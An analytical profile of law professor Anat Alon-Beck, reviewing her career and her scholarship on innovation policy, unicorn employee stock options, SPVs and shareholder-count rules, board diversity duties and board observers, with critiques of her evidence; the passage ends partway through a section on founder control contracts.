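# Anat Alon-Beck: career, corporate law scholarship and writing on AI companies

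## Education, law practice and academic posts

Anat Alon-Beck is a professor of law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. She studies corporate governance, venture capital and large private companies, especially unicorns, which are privately held, venture-backed startups valued at $1 billion or more. Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares, usually with special rights. Those investors often hope to cash out through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the company must disclose far more about its business. Her work on boards concerns fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and others in positions of trust to act with care and loyalty for those they serve.

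Scholars of startups get questions about AI companies because the best-known ones, such as ChatGPT's developer OpenAI and Claude's developer Anthropic, grew as startups that raised billions of dollars without an IPO. In May 2026 both companies warned that they might not recognise share transfers they had not authorised, and Alon-Beck responded on the CLS Blue Sky Blog with *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*. She based the post on an article about unicorns in general that she and John Livingstone had written roughly four years earlier.

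Alon-Beck practiced law before becoming an academic. According to her 2021 curriculum vitae, she earned an LL.B., a first degree in law, at Tel Aviv University in December 2004, and in 2004 and 2005 she was a trainee at a Tel Aviv firm, where she worked on mergers and venture capital deals. She earned an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Cornell Law School in May 2006, then spent 2006 and 2007 as a corporate associate at Phillips Lytle in Albany, New York. She worked on venture deals there too, so she had handled startup financings about a decade before she began publishing on them.

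In 2009 she returned to Cornell for a year as a research fellow. From 2011 to 2013 she advised Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, and wrote speeches for him. She completed a J.S.D., the research doctorate in law, at Cornell in January 2015. Robert C. Hockett chaired her doctoral committee, and the other members were Lynn A. Stout, Theodore Eisenberg, Saule Omarova and John J. Barceló III.

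### The Coalition Model

Her dissertation was titled "The Coalition Model". Three years later she published the model in a law review article, *The Coalition Model, a Private-Public Strategic Innovation Policy Model for Encouraging Entrepreneurship* (Alon-Beck, 2018), in which she thanked all five members of her dissertation committee. The article is more about innovation policy than corporate law. She worried that Americans were starting fewer companies, citing an international survey in which the US rate of entrepreneurial activity had fallen from 14 to 12 percent. That drop is thin support for a national programme, and most of her argument rests on a financing gap that would exist at either rate.

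The gap is commonly called the "Valley of Death". Government grants and corporate research budgets pay for basic research. Wealthy individuals and further grants often pay for the next step, proving that an invention works. Venture capitalists traditionally invest once there is a product to develop. Between those two stages, few investors want a firm that has a working technology but nothing yet to sell. Investors also know much less about the technology than the founders do, which creates what economists call the "lemons" problem. Buyers who cannot tell good firms from bad ones offer all of them a middling price, which gives the good ones reason to stay away.

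Alon-Beck gives several reasons for the government to step in here. Society gains more from a radical invention than its inventor can collect in profit, so private investors put in too little. A public award can also show private investors that somebody competent has looked at the firm. She adds that big listed companies had cut back on long-term research to please shareholders, and that since the financial crisis even venture capitalists had preferred later and safer stages. She also cites a study by Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner in which 90 percent of early-stage firms that failed to get venture capital went under. This figure is weaker evidence than she suggests, because investors presumably rejected some of those firms for their poor prospects, and a public fund would have lost money on them too.

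Her doctoral committee supplied much of the theory. Hockett and Omarova had argued that a government can supervise a market from outside, write the rules that make it possible, or buy, lend and invest as private parties do, but for public ends. Alon-Beck builds on the idea of the government as investor. She takes from Stout the criticism that a fixation on share prices makes managers short-sighted. The growth theory comes from the economist Robert Solow, who held that technological innovation is the source of lasting growth.

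Alon-Beck's practical proposal is a fund called the Matchmaker. A federal agency would put money into early-stage firms whose technology it might later want to buy, and private professionals would choose the investments. The fund would be structured like an ordinary venture capital fund, with the agency as the passive investor (the "limited partner") and the professionals as its managers (the "general partner"), earning the usual fee of 2 percent a year plus up to 20 percent of the profits. Candidates would bid for the job, and the winners would have to invest their own capital and bring in other private investors. Alon-Beck wants these conditions because of cases such as New York City's Discovery Fund, a $76 million fund from 1995 that is generally regarded as a failure. All of its money came from the city's public sector and utilities, and its managers did not have to match any of it.

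The managers would also get an option to buy out the agency's stake within five years for what the agency had paid plus 5 to 7 percent interest. Suppose the agency supplies $40 million of a $100 million fund, and the fund doubles in five years, making the agency's share worth $80 million. If the interest is annual and compounds, the managers can buy that share for $51 million to $56 million and keep the difference. If the fund loses half its value, the managers won't exercise the option and the agency loses $20 million. The public therefore bears its full share of the losses but gets only a small, capped share of the gains. Alon-Beck believes that new technology brings society large benefits that don't appear in the fund's accounts. If so, the deal can still be sensible, but the case for it depends entirely on benefits that are hard to measure.

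She took the option from Israel, her main example. In 1991 the Israeli government tried to create a venture capital industry with a programme called Inbal, which guaranteed up to 70 percent of the initial assets of four funds traded on the stock exchange. It failed. Inbal protected investors against losses but offered them nothing extra for success, and its managers faced investment restrictions and had to write long periodic reports. Its successor, Yozma, reversed the incentives. The government put up $100 million, of which $80 million went into ten private funds and the rest directly into companies. It took about 40 percent of each fund and gave the private partners the right to buy it out cheaply. Each fund also had to include an Israeli financial institution and an experienced foreign investor, so that the local managers would learn the trade. The ten funds raised a little over $200 million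 at the start and came to manage $2.9 billion.

It is doubtful how far this applies to the United States. Before Yozma, Israel had only one active venture fund, while the United States already had Silicon Valley, which Israeli officials went to study as a model. Alon-Beck acknowledges that Israel's reasons for intervening differed from American conditions. Gil Avnimelech, an economist on whom she relies for the Israeli history, attributed Yozma's success partly to its design, but also to favourable background conditions, years of Israeli experimentation and a rising market for technology shares. She quotes his explanation in a footnote but draws her lessons almost entirely from the programme's design.

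Alon-Beck also gives American examples, though none is quite a Matchmaker. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, chose its own technical problems, paid for university computer science departments, and moved money away from groups that produced little. She credits it with the invention of the Internet. The Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress set up in 1982, requires the large research agencies to reserve part of their outside research budgets for small firms, and awards about $2.5 billion a year. Its support ends before the stage at which a firm must find private money or a government contract, and she wants the Matchmaker to work at that stage. In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that the Central Intelligence Agency started in 1999, is the closest to a Matchmaker. It also shows the political risk of her pay scheme. In-Q-Tel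 let its staff invest alongside the fund, as private firms do, and in 2005 the *New York Post* compared the arrangement to the partnerships through which Enron executives had enriched themselves.

Alon-Beck sets out the standard objections to state-run enterprise: nobody monitors public managers properly, the treasury will bail them out, some will be corrupt, and politicians will steer money to their supporters. Her answers are uneven. She offers a real mechanism against political interference: independent managers with their own money at stake. She mostly replies to concerns about corruption and weak monitoring by saying that private companies suffer from them too, which is true but does little to show that a public fund would cope equally well. She says a government can prevent bailouts by imposing a hard budget limit, but does not explain what would make the government keep to it. She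 also describes the funds as not-for-profit corporations while promising their managers a fifth of the profits, without explaining how the two fit together.

Alon-Beck acknowledges some limits of the Coalition Model, chiefly that a single model may not suit every region and agency. She closes by writing that the model "is proving to be successful" in America, but the article contains no results from any Matchmaker fund. The model is better read as an untested design with one strong foreign precedent.

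In 2018, she defended a fund whose shares do not trade by citing research that private firms take more risks on new ideas, partly because outside investors cannot watch every setback. That argument seems at odds with her 2026 writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, where she accused Silicon Valley of "using opacity as a growth strategy". The two positions are compatible, since a laboratory-stage startup is very different from a company with investors around the world, but her emphasis had shifted from getting startups funded to what the funded ones owe other people.

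### Dickinson, New York University and Case Western Reserve

Alon-Beck began teaching in a business department at Dickinson College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where she was an adjunct professor from 2012 and a visiting assistant professor from 2014 to 2017. From 2017 to 2019 she held the Jacobson fellowship in law and business, a postdoctoral post at New York University School of Law. During those years she published The Coalition Model and her first article on unicorns, which dealt with employees' stock options (rights to buy company shares later at a price fixed when the company grants them). She joined Case Western Reserve as an assistant professor in 2019, according to her 2022 curriculum vitae.

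The university's notices give different ranks for her after that. Jessica Berg, then co-dean of the law school, announced Alon-Beck's promotion to associate professor at a ceremony on 15 May 2023, according to Case Western Reserve University's *2023 Celebration of Faculty* (2023). The promotion seems not to have included tenure, which the report mentions for several of her colleagues but not for her. She was also not among the people in Case Western Reserve University's *Five New Tenured Faculty at CWRU School of Law* (2023), published the month before. In autumn 2024, a short press item, Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Elon Musk's battle for free speech*, still called her an assistant professor. Somebody probably copied an old title, since a co-dean's public announcement of a promotion is much better evidence than a one-paragraph digest of a news story.

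Dean Paul Rose announced in 2025 that Alon-Beck had become a full professor with tenure, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law school celebrates faculty achievements and contributions* (3 June 2025). The law school's *Faculty* list in the university bulletin now gives her title as Professor of Law. She was therefore an assistant professor from 2019, an associate professor from 2023 and a full professor from 2025, though these dates could be off by the few weeks that usually separate an announcement from the start of an appointment.

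The byline of her May 2026 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog lists Alon-Beck as a visiting scholar at Harvard Law School and a professor at Case Western Reserve. It gives no start or end date for the visit, and her Case Western Reserve University profile does not mention Harvard.

In January 2022, Alon-Beck was elected to the executive committee of the Section on Transactional Law & Skills at the Association of American Law Schools, a group of almost 200 schools, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck elected to serve on Association of American Law Schools* (2022). That year she also became head of the academic subcommittee of the American Bar Association's committee on private equity and venture capital.

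Outside the law reviews, her main outlet has been a *Forbes* column, which she began in January 2020. One of her first pieces covered a visit to Cleveland by Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck writes about Hester M. Peirce's visit to Cleveland*, 2020). By the spring of 2022 she was writing about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the old dispute over what corporations are for (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck writes pieces published by Forbes*, 2022). The columns are opinion pieces on the week's news and are a weaker guide to her considered views than her articles. They do show that she was interested in AI fairly early, since she wrote one on artificial intelligence in the corporate boardroom in February 2021, more than five years before her post on OpenAI and Anthropic.

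## Employees and investors in large private companies

### Options that employees cannot afford to use

Startups that are short of cash have long paid employees partly in stock options. Employees accept lower salaries, and if the company goes public, they can buy shares at the price set when the options were granted and sell them at the market price. Alon-Beck (2019), in *Unicorn Stock Options*, argues that this bargain stopped working once successful companies began putting off their IPOs. Startups used to go public or find a buyer about four years after their founding, but by the time she wrote, the average was eleven years.

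Option contracts were still written for the shorter wait. In a typical plan, a quarter of the options vest, or become usable, after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. Employees who stay have up to ten years from the grant to exercise their options, which means buying the shares at the fixed price, but those who leave usually have ninety days before the options lapse.

Suppose an engineer leaves with 10,000 vested options at $5 each, and the shares are now worth $50. She must pay $50,000 to exercise them. On paper she has gained $450,000, and she may owe tax on that gain immediately, although she can't sell any shares to pay it. At an illustrative rate of 35 percent, the tax is $157,500, so she needs $207,500 in cash within ninety days. If she can't raise it, she forfeits the options. If she borrows it and a buyer later takes over the company at $10 a share, she gets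 back $100,000, less than half of what she put in.

The tax depends on the kind of option. With an ordinary ("nonstatutory") option, the whole $450,000 counts as income when she exercises it. With an "incentive" stock option, she normally owes no regular income tax until she sells the shares, but exercising it can still trigger the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that allows fewer tax breaks.

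Employees of Good Technology, a unicorn that filed for an IPO in 2014 and never completed it, lost money in much this way. The board turned down an offer of $825 million in March 2015 and sold the company for $425 million that September. Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which pays them back before common stockholders receive anything, and Good's preferred investors recovered their money. The employees held common stock, which had fallen from $4.32 a share to 44 cents in a year. Some had borrowed to pay the tax on their options. Others had bought extra shares because they expected an IPO and didn't know the company was in trouble.

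Alon-Beck also argues that frustration over options drives employees out of unicorns, but her evidence for this is less convincing. Her main example is Uber, which gave the average software engineer $157,000 a year in equity, compared with $59,000 at Google, yet had an average employee tenure of only 1.2 years. A company that hires quickly has many recent arrivals, which lowers average tenure even if nobody leaves. Uber was also facing lawsuits over sexual misconduct, which she acknowledges in a footnote. She points to Airbnb, which had no such trouble and an average tenure of 1.64 years, but Airbnb was also growing fast. She also complains that the ninety-day rule traps people in their jobs, which seems to contradict her point about turnover. Both could be true, since an employee with a large gain at stake may stay while a recent hire leaves.

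Companies had already begun to change their terms, but she finds a flaw in each alternative. Pinterest let employees with two years' service keep their options for seven years after leaving. Longer windows favour people who leave over people who stay, and incentive options still lose their tax advantage ninety days after an employee leaves. Restricted stock units, which are promises of shares or cash, have no exercise price, but employees can't sell them before an IPO. Some companies arrange for one large investor to buy employees' shares, as the Japanese technology group SoftBank did at Uber in December 2017. That deal excluded many of the employees she was worried about, because sellers needed at least 10,000 shares and had to be accredited investors, the SEC's category for people it considers wealthy or expert enough to take private-market risks.

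Congress tried to help with a 2017 law that lets some employees postpone the tax for up to five years if their company offers equity to 80 percent of its employees. The tax remains due even if the shares have fallen, so an employee in the engineer's position could still owe $157,500 on shares worth $100,000.

Alon-Beck wants Congress to revise the tax rules again, but her more detailed proposals concern securities law. She would count employees toward the number of shareholders that requires a private company to report publicly. She would also tighten Rule 701, which lets private companies pay staff in shares without registering them. In 2018 Congress raised from $5 million to $10 million the amount a company could award in twelve months before it had to give employees financial statements and a description of the risks. Under her proposal, a unicorn would have to tell employees which investors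 get paid before them in a sale, how much debt it has and what its shares are worth each quarter. An independent auditor would check the accounts before larger awards. She suggests reserving the most extensive requirements for companies with perhaps $200 million of equity outstanding.

The blog freewritings.law noted in 2018, when the paper was still a draft, that the SEC was leaning toward less disclosure and more flexibility under Rule 701, contrary to her proposal. Her focus on the $10 million threshold is also open to objection, because at Uber's average, about 64 engineers' annual awards would exceed it. The largest unicorns could hardly stay below it while paying thousands of people in equity. Raising the threshold mattered more to smaller companies, while her list of what employees should learn is the more important part of the proposal for the largest ones.

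The legal scholar Abraham Cable had examined the same options in 2017, and his work supports her on disclosure. John Crawford explains in *Abe Cable on Stock Options at Unicorn Start-Ups* that the law excuses companies from informing employees partly because insiders supposedly know how the business is doing. Cable finds this plausible at a small startup but not at a unicorn, where he thinks employee number 10,001 knows little more than an outsider.

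The late hire's problem is different from the engineer's. The company set her option price at a recent, high valuation. If the valuation falls, her options are worthless and she has no reason to exercise them. She owes no exercise price or tax, but she has lost the salary she gave up to get the options. A longer exercise window or a tax deferral wouldn't help her, and she needs the information before she takes the job. Alon-Beck mentions worthless options but builds most of her argument on the choice between exercising and forfeiting, which is mainly a problem for people who joined early.

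### Inspection rights and pressure for an IPO

Employees who become shareholders may also be able to get information under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. In *Bargaining Inequality*, circulated in draft in 2021 and published in 2022, Alon-Beck found that 97 percent of American unicorns are Delaware companies. She also read technology companies' IPO filings and found that more and more of them made employees waive their inspection right to receive options. The waiver lasts until the company first sells shares to the public. She says the waiver became popular after a widely reported case involving the software company Domo.

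Section 220 protects only shareholders, so it doesn't directly help someone deciding whether to become one. In principle, the engineer in the example could buy a single share for $5 and ask to see the books before deciding about the other 9,999, but the waiver prevents this.

Delaware courts had held that a company can't remove the inspection right through its charter or bylaws. When Alon-Beck wrote, they had not decided whether an employee could sign it away in a separate contract. A company can argue that employees are free to trade a right for something valuable, and that inspection exposes confidential data to people who may soon work for a competitor. She answers that many employees didn't know what they were signing, and that some alleged their employers had misled them or withheld copies before they signed. That is a good argument against hidden waivers, but a company could address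 it by explaining the clause clearly. Her concern about oversight is harder to address, because even an employee who fully understands the waiver loses a means of investigating wrongdoing by the company's leaders.

Employees can also press for an IPO, which would give them a market for their shares and regular public financial statements. In a September 2019 column for Bloomberg Law, Alon-Beck argued that employees, more than owners, might now be pushing startups to go public. Her example was Airbnb, where the *New York Times* had reported that employees wanted an IPO so they could finally benefit from their options. Airbnb had just announced that it would go public in 2020, and it did. She returned to the power of technology workers in a 2020 article, *When Employees Revolt*.

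Airbnb is only one company, and it may have had other reasons to go public. A company can also relieve the pressure by letting employees sell some shares privately, as Uber did in one of her own examples. The employees get cash, and the company stays private without disclosing anything more to outsiders.

### The investors who made waiting possible

A company that delays its IPO needs another source of money. *Alternative Venture Capital* (Alon-Beck, 2020) describes the investors who began to provide it alongside traditional venture funds. These were large corporations' investment arms, SoftBank, sovereign wealth funds (which invest for governments), and mutual funds and hedge funds, which until then had mostly bought listed shares.

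SoftBank's Vision Fund took $45 billion from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and $15 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them* (Alon-Beck and Livingstone, 2022). Sovereign funds had tended to give their money to professional managers, but some were now opening offices in Palo Alto and buying stakes in startups themselves.

This money delays IPOs in two ways. It replaces capital that a growing company would once have had to raise from the public, because companies can sell unlimited amounts of unregistered shares to accredited investors. In 2018 they raised about $1.5 trillion under the most popular exemption from registration. The money also gives founders more control over when the company is sold or goes public. A venture fund usually wants a sale or an IPO fairly soon because it has to return cash to its own investors, but when many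 investors compete for a stake, the founders can demand terms that let them refuse. Snapchat, for instance, sold several series of preferred shares without voting rights.

The initial decline in IPOs began before the new investors arrived, although their money can explain why unicorns wait so long to go public. The United States averaged just over 300 IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000 and 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. Most of that drop came well before the Vision Fund existed and before Congress loosened the rules on private companies in 2012. Alon-Beck cites research that attributes the decline partly to founders who prefer to keep control and found it increasingly easy to do so. On that account, the new investors' money helped founders keep the control they already wanted.

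In 2020 the SEC widened access to private investments, and the Labor Department said workplace retirement plans could put some of their money into private equity. Supporters thought it unfair that only institutions and the rich could invest in unicorns. Alon-Beck objects that small investors would be entering a market with little disclosure, where corporations and governments may invest for reasons besides profit and large investors can negotiate protections for themselves. She opens with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder deceived wealthy and experienced investors without having to publish audited accounts. Her warning is fair, but Enron deceived investors while filing public reports, so disclosure would not necessarily have protected those who invested in Theranos.

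### How SPVs keep a company's shareholder count low

Section 12(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1964, requires a private company to report publicly once it has enough holders of record, even if it never holds an IPO. Holders of record are the people or entities on the company's own list of shareholders. As Alon-Beck and Livingstone described the law in 2022, the requirement applied to a company with more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 holders of record of one class of shares or at least 500 who were not accredited investors.

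The limit had been 500 holders in total until the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. That law also excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. Facebook had passed the old limit, which was one reason it went public that year, with 1,070 holders of record.

A company can have far fewer holders of record than investors. If 500 people buy through one broker that holds the shares in its own name, they count as one holder of record. Brokers and similar institutions held about 24 percent of shares this way in 1964 and over 85 percent by 2010, according to SEC figures.

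A special purpose vehicle (SPV) set up to pool investors' money and hold one company's shares has the same effect in private companies. If 40 SPVs with 100 investors each buy into a startup, 4,000 people have money in it, but the company can list only 40 holders.

The startup Mercury similarly used a single SPV to raise about $5 million from some 2,500 people, nearly 30 percent of whom invested less than $500. The SPV grouped them on one line of Mercury's shareholder list, and the company wrote on its blog that this had kept it from triggering Section 12(g).

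SPVs also spare a startup from dealing with hundreds of small shareholders, and they let investors back one company without committing to a whole fund. Alon-Beck and Livingstone think venture firms use them to reward favoured clients with access to sought-after startups. They compare this to "IPO spinning", in which investment banks gave underpriced shares to executives to win their companies' business. SPV investors take on extra risks, including fees they may not fully understand and managers who overstate what the shares are worth.

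The SEC has an anti-circumvention rule, Rule 12g5-1(b)(3). If a company knows, or has reason to know, that investors are holding shares in a particular form "primarily" to get around Section 12(g), it must count the people behind the entity. In the example, the 40 holders would become 4,000. But it is difficult to prove that evasion was the primary purpose. Even Mercury could say that it mainly wanted simpler paperwork, since its SPV also let it deal with one investor instead of the whole group. In 2012 the SEC conceded that the rule might apply only in limited circumstances.

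It is unclear how many companies keep their shareholder counts low this way. Alon-Beck and Livingstone searched IPO filings for a statement that the company had more shareholders than its list showed. They found it at a total of 11 companies in the twelve years before the JOBS Act and at an average of 49 companies a year afterwards. The example they print is boilerplate and gives no total, so it can't show how many investors the list left out or whether SPVs were the reason.

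They also list the holders of record at 59 unicorns that went public. Since 2012, five had more than 2,000, including Uber and Palantir. They treat these as violations, but the totals may include employees whom the law no longer counts, so they aren't necessarily violations. More than half of the 59 had fewer than 500 holders, which is within even the old limit. These companies may have had few investors, or brokers and SPVs may have held shares for many more.

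### The remedy and the case against it

Alon-Beck and Livingstone want the SEC to redefine "held of record" so that the count includes the people who benefit from the shares and decide how to vote them. They would also delete "primarily" from the anti-circumvention rule. They ask Congress to restore employees to the count and to add a test based on the value of the shares in public hands. The SEC said in 2012 that it had the authority to redefine "held of record", although some argue that only Congress can.

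Looking through an SPV requires identifying its investors, which can take several steps. SoftBank held its stake in the delivery company DoorDash through a Cayman Islands company owned by a partnership that belonged to the Vision Fund. Alon-Beck and Livingstone suggest using the federal register of company owners that Congress had recently ordered. But the register was designed to cover people who control an entity or own at least 25 percent of it, so it could miss an investor who owns 1 percent of a 100-person SPV. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

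A more basic objection to forcing these companies to report comes from Usha Rodrigues, a law professor whom Alon-Beck and Livingstone cite. She argues that Congress wrote Section 12(g) for companies whose shares already traded widely outside the stock exchanges, not to push private companies with little trading into public reporting. Alon-Beck and Livingstone partly accept this and would combine the new count with a measure of trading volume, but they do not say how much trading would be enough to require reporting.

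A company that reports must also pay auditors and lawyers, faces more lawsuits, and may have to reveal plans that competitors can use. When SEC chairman Gary Gensler put Section 12(g) on the agency's agenda for 2022, commissioners Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman opposed changes that might make it harder to raise capital. Alon-Beck and Livingstone reply that large private companies have no trouble finding money. That is probably true of the largest ones, but they could turn small investors away to avoid reporting and still raise money. Mercury, for example, could have taken its $5 million from a few funds instead of 2,500 people. Counting employees would likewise give companies a reason to grant shares to fewer of them, which would hurt the people Alon-Beck set out to protect in 2019.

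If shareholders sell their stakes to SPVs without a company's consent, a look-through rule could raise the company's shareholder count and require it to report. OpenAI and Anthropic warned about this kind of unapproved transfer in May 2026.

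## Directors' duties, board observers and Delaware law

### The proposed duty to diversify

Pension funds and asset managers own so many shares that their votes often decide who sits on a company's board. In *No More Old Boys' Club* (2021), Alon-Beck, Agmon-Gonnen and Rosenblum argue that this power carries a duty to get more women elected. Michal Agmon-Gonnen is a judge in Tel Aviv, and Darren Rosenblum is a law professor at McGill University.

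"No More Old Boys' Club" starts from the fiduciary duty that institutional investors already owe to the people whose money they manage. It argues that boards whose members are all alike are prone to groupthink, agreeing too easily and missing risks. An investor that wants good long-term returns should therefore use its votes to change such boards, and one that never tries could be breaching its duty. In 2019 men held 80 percent of board seats and 96 percent of chief executive posts.

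The article says investors "may already have" this duty, but also that the United States would need legal reform before investors could properly weigh women's equality. It says American funds may pursue a social benefit only if the investment is at least as good financially as the alternatives. So the argument depends heavily on whether diverse boards make more money. If they do, ordinary prudence already favours them and a special duty adds little; otherwise, American law at most permits a fund to prefer them.

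There is better evidence on how boards exclude women than on how including them affects profits. Directors tend to recruit people they know, often from other boards. Alon-Beck and colleagues cite research by Stefanie Johnson, David Hekman and Elsa Chan, who found that a lone woman among the finalists for a job had statistically no chance of getting it. Her chances rose sharply when there was a second woman. But that study covered academic hiring at a university, and boards usually fill seats much less formally.

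On profits, they cite a 2009 study by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira as part of a scholarly consensus that companies suffer from a lack of diversity. Adams and Ferreira found that boards with more women monitored managers more closely, but that the average effect on company performance was negative. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School drew on research of this kind in 2021 when he warned that a diversity rule proposed by the Nasdaq stock exchange could lower share prices.

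The article also defends equality for its own sake, since women are half the population and half the workforce. That is a good argument to make to a legislature but a harder one to make to a fund manager, whose clients chose her to invest their savings and may disagree with her about equality.

Alon-Beck and colleagues suggest that investors could achieve more than quotas, but their own figures favor quotas. At the end of 2019, women held 45 percent of board seats at large listed companies in France and 40 percent in Norway, which both had quotas, compared with an average of about 21 percent in OECD countries without them. Investors can also lose interest. In 2020 Goldman Sachs said it would not take a company public without at least one diverse director, but it dropped the policy in 2025. Alon-Beck and colleagues warn that voluntary measures come and go, and the reversal supports this, but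 it weakens their claim that many investors already act as if they had a duty.

In *A Duty to Diversify* (2022), Alon-Beck, Agmon-Gonnen and Rosenblum extend the duty to boards themselves, and from gender to race. White directors held 84 percent of board seats at Fortune 500 companies. Chris Brummer and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had argued that directors may pursue diversity as part of their job, and Alon-Beck and her co-authors respond that directors must pursue it.

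Their legal argument relies on *Caremark*, a 1996 case in which a Delaware judge held that directors must monitor whether their company obeys the law. Directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, which requires a sustained or systematic failure that they know about. Alon-Beck and her colleagues argue that a board that systematically neglects diversity could be liable under this test. A board that adopted an informed plan would be safe because courts would apply the business judgment rule and not second-guess the plan.

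The analogy with *Caremark* is loose. That case concerned compliance with existing laws, and no Delaware law requires a diverse board. Bad faith also has to be conscious, while the article says unconscious bias may explain some of the exclusion. The article cites shareholder suits against Oracle, Facebook and Monster Beverage as signs of change, but federal judges had already dismissed the Oracle and Facebook suits by the time it came out.

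A 2018 California law required public companies based in the state to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019, and up to three by the end of 2021, depending on the board's size. A 2020 law added a requirement for directors from under-represented communities. Judges in Los Angeles struck down both laws in the spring of 2022 for violating the equal protection guarantee in California's constitution.

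Nasdaq's rule, which the SEC approved in August 2021, was milder. Most listed companies had to have two diverse directors or explain why they didn't. In September 2022 Alon-Beck and three co-authors wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the challenge to the rule was part of a pushback by "conservative legal groups". In December 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out the rule by nine votes to eight, holding that the SEC had lacked the authority to approve it.

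None of these rulings concerned fiduciary duty, and a fund remains free to vote for more women if it thinks that will help its clients. But a fiduciary duty to elect women, enforced by courts, could put every pension fund in the position of a shareholder who challenged California's 2018 law. A federal appeals court had earlier let him sue because he had plausibly alleged that the law "requires or encourages him to discriminate on the basis of sex". The authors proposed the duty as an alternative to state mandates, but it might well face the same constitutional objection, and Delaware's courts have not adopted it.

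### What board observers can do

A board observer, often sent by an investor, attends board meetings without a vote. Alon-Beck has studied observers with Nizan Geslevich Packin, a law professor at Baruch College in New York. Packin and Alon-Beck (2024) explain in *The Board Whisperers* that observers can read the board's papers, ask questions and offer advice. Their rights come from a contract with the company, and they generally owe it no fiduciary duties.

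Observers are common in venture capital. In a survey of 147 chief financial officers of venture funds in late 2023, 82 percent said their fund used observers in at least one company, including all those at funds with more than $500 million under management. The survey counted funds, so it doesn't show how many startups have an observer. Packin and Alon-Beck (2026), in *The Impact Observer*, caution that the respondents were a small, self-selected group.

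Investors mainly like observer seats because they provide information without liability. A director who approves a misleading IPO filing can be personally liable to the people who bought shares. In *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that this liability did not extend to non-voting observers. Foreign investors have also used observer seats to follow a company without the control that might alarm the federal committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The committee has since tried to close this loophole.

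Antitrust law provides another reason, because it limits people's ability to serve on the boards of competing companies. In 2024 Packin and Alon-Beck presented Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI as a way to comply with that rule. Microsoft gave up the seat that July under regulatory scrutiny. In January 2025, in a filing in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the federal antitrust agencies said observers can sometimes count as directors under the rule, so the antitrust advantage now looks much smaller than Packin and Alon-Beck first suggested.

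If an investor backs two rival startups, a director it appoints to one board would breach her duty of loyalty by passing that company's pricing and product plans to the other. *The Board Observer* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that an observer has no such duty, so the startup depends on whatever confidentiality clause it negotiated. These contracts often let the company withhold trade secrets from an observer with ties to a competitor. Observers also do not share in the company's attorney-client privilege. If one is present when the company's lawyer discusses a lawsuit, the other side may later be able to demand an account of the conversation.

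Packin and Alon-Beck's proposals have become more specific. In a May 2024 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, they called for "more robust guidelines" but said little about what these should contain. Their full article, *Board Observers*, proposed further work on disclosure, liability and accountability. By 2026 they wanted contracts that confine the observer to listening and advising, barriers around competitively sensitive information, rules to protect legal privilege, and early consultation with regulators. These precautions are sensible, but they leave enforcement to the company, and a young startup may be reluctant to sue an investor whose money it needs.

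*The Impact Observer* also proposes a new use for board observers: warning when a public benefit corporation drifts from its purpose. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Packin and Alon-Beck propose the role because the law does little to enforce this balance. Delaware largely shields the directors from damages unless they act in bad faith, and shareholders rarely sue over a neglected mission. An observer could speak more freely than a director because she would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

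An impact observer with no vote can't stop a board that ignores her, and if the company can end her contract, she may hesitate to annoy it. The direct evidence for impact observers is a survey of about a dozen lawyers and investors. Most expected such an observer to spot problems sooner than the directors would, while a few expected the role to be window-dressing. None of them was reporting on how an impact observer had performed.

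### Directors who serve both a startup and a fund

Venture funds often want a vote as well as information, so they bargain for the right to appoint directors. A fund partner who joins a startup's board is a "dual fiduciary", with duties to both the startup and the fund. In 2022 Alon-Beck was writing a book chapter on the subject, "Dual Fiduciaries, Corporate Law and Unicorns", and a paper with Miriam Schwartz.

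The two duties conflict most sharply when the startup is for sale. Suppose the fund is entitled to the first $40 million of any sale price, and the founders and employees, who hold common stock, get the rest. A buyer offers $40 million. If the company waits, it is equally likely to sell for $100 million or end up worthless. Waiting is worth $50 million on average, so the company as a whole should refuse the offer. But the fund gets $40 million if the company sells now and only $20 million on average if it waits.

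According to Packin and Alon-Beck, courts in Delaware and Israel hold that a director appointed by a fund owes loyalty to the company first. If she simply follows the fund's instructions, a court may decide that the fund controls the company and owes duties to the other shareholders. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) warns that several recent Delaware opinions highlight the risk of personal liability for these directors and for the investors who appoint them.

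Sepe (2013), in *Intruders in the Boardroom*, argues that undivided loyalty to common shareholders is outdated for directors appointed by a particular investor. He may be right. If the chance of the $100 million sale in the example were only 30 percent, waiting would be worth $30 million and the company should take the $40 million. The common shareholders would still prefer to wait, because they get nothing from the $40 million sale and have nothing to lose. A director who served only them would therefore vote to wait, against the company's interest. An observer avoids the legal conflict because she doesn't vote, though the fund that sent her can still press for the earlier sale in other ways.

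### How far founders can contract around the board

Delaware law gives the board the power to manage a company, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Founders who want to keep control after an IPO have often used a separate contract instead of the charter. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed one with its founder, Ken Moelis, when it went public in 2014. Under the contract, the board needed his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including issuing shares and choosing senior officers.

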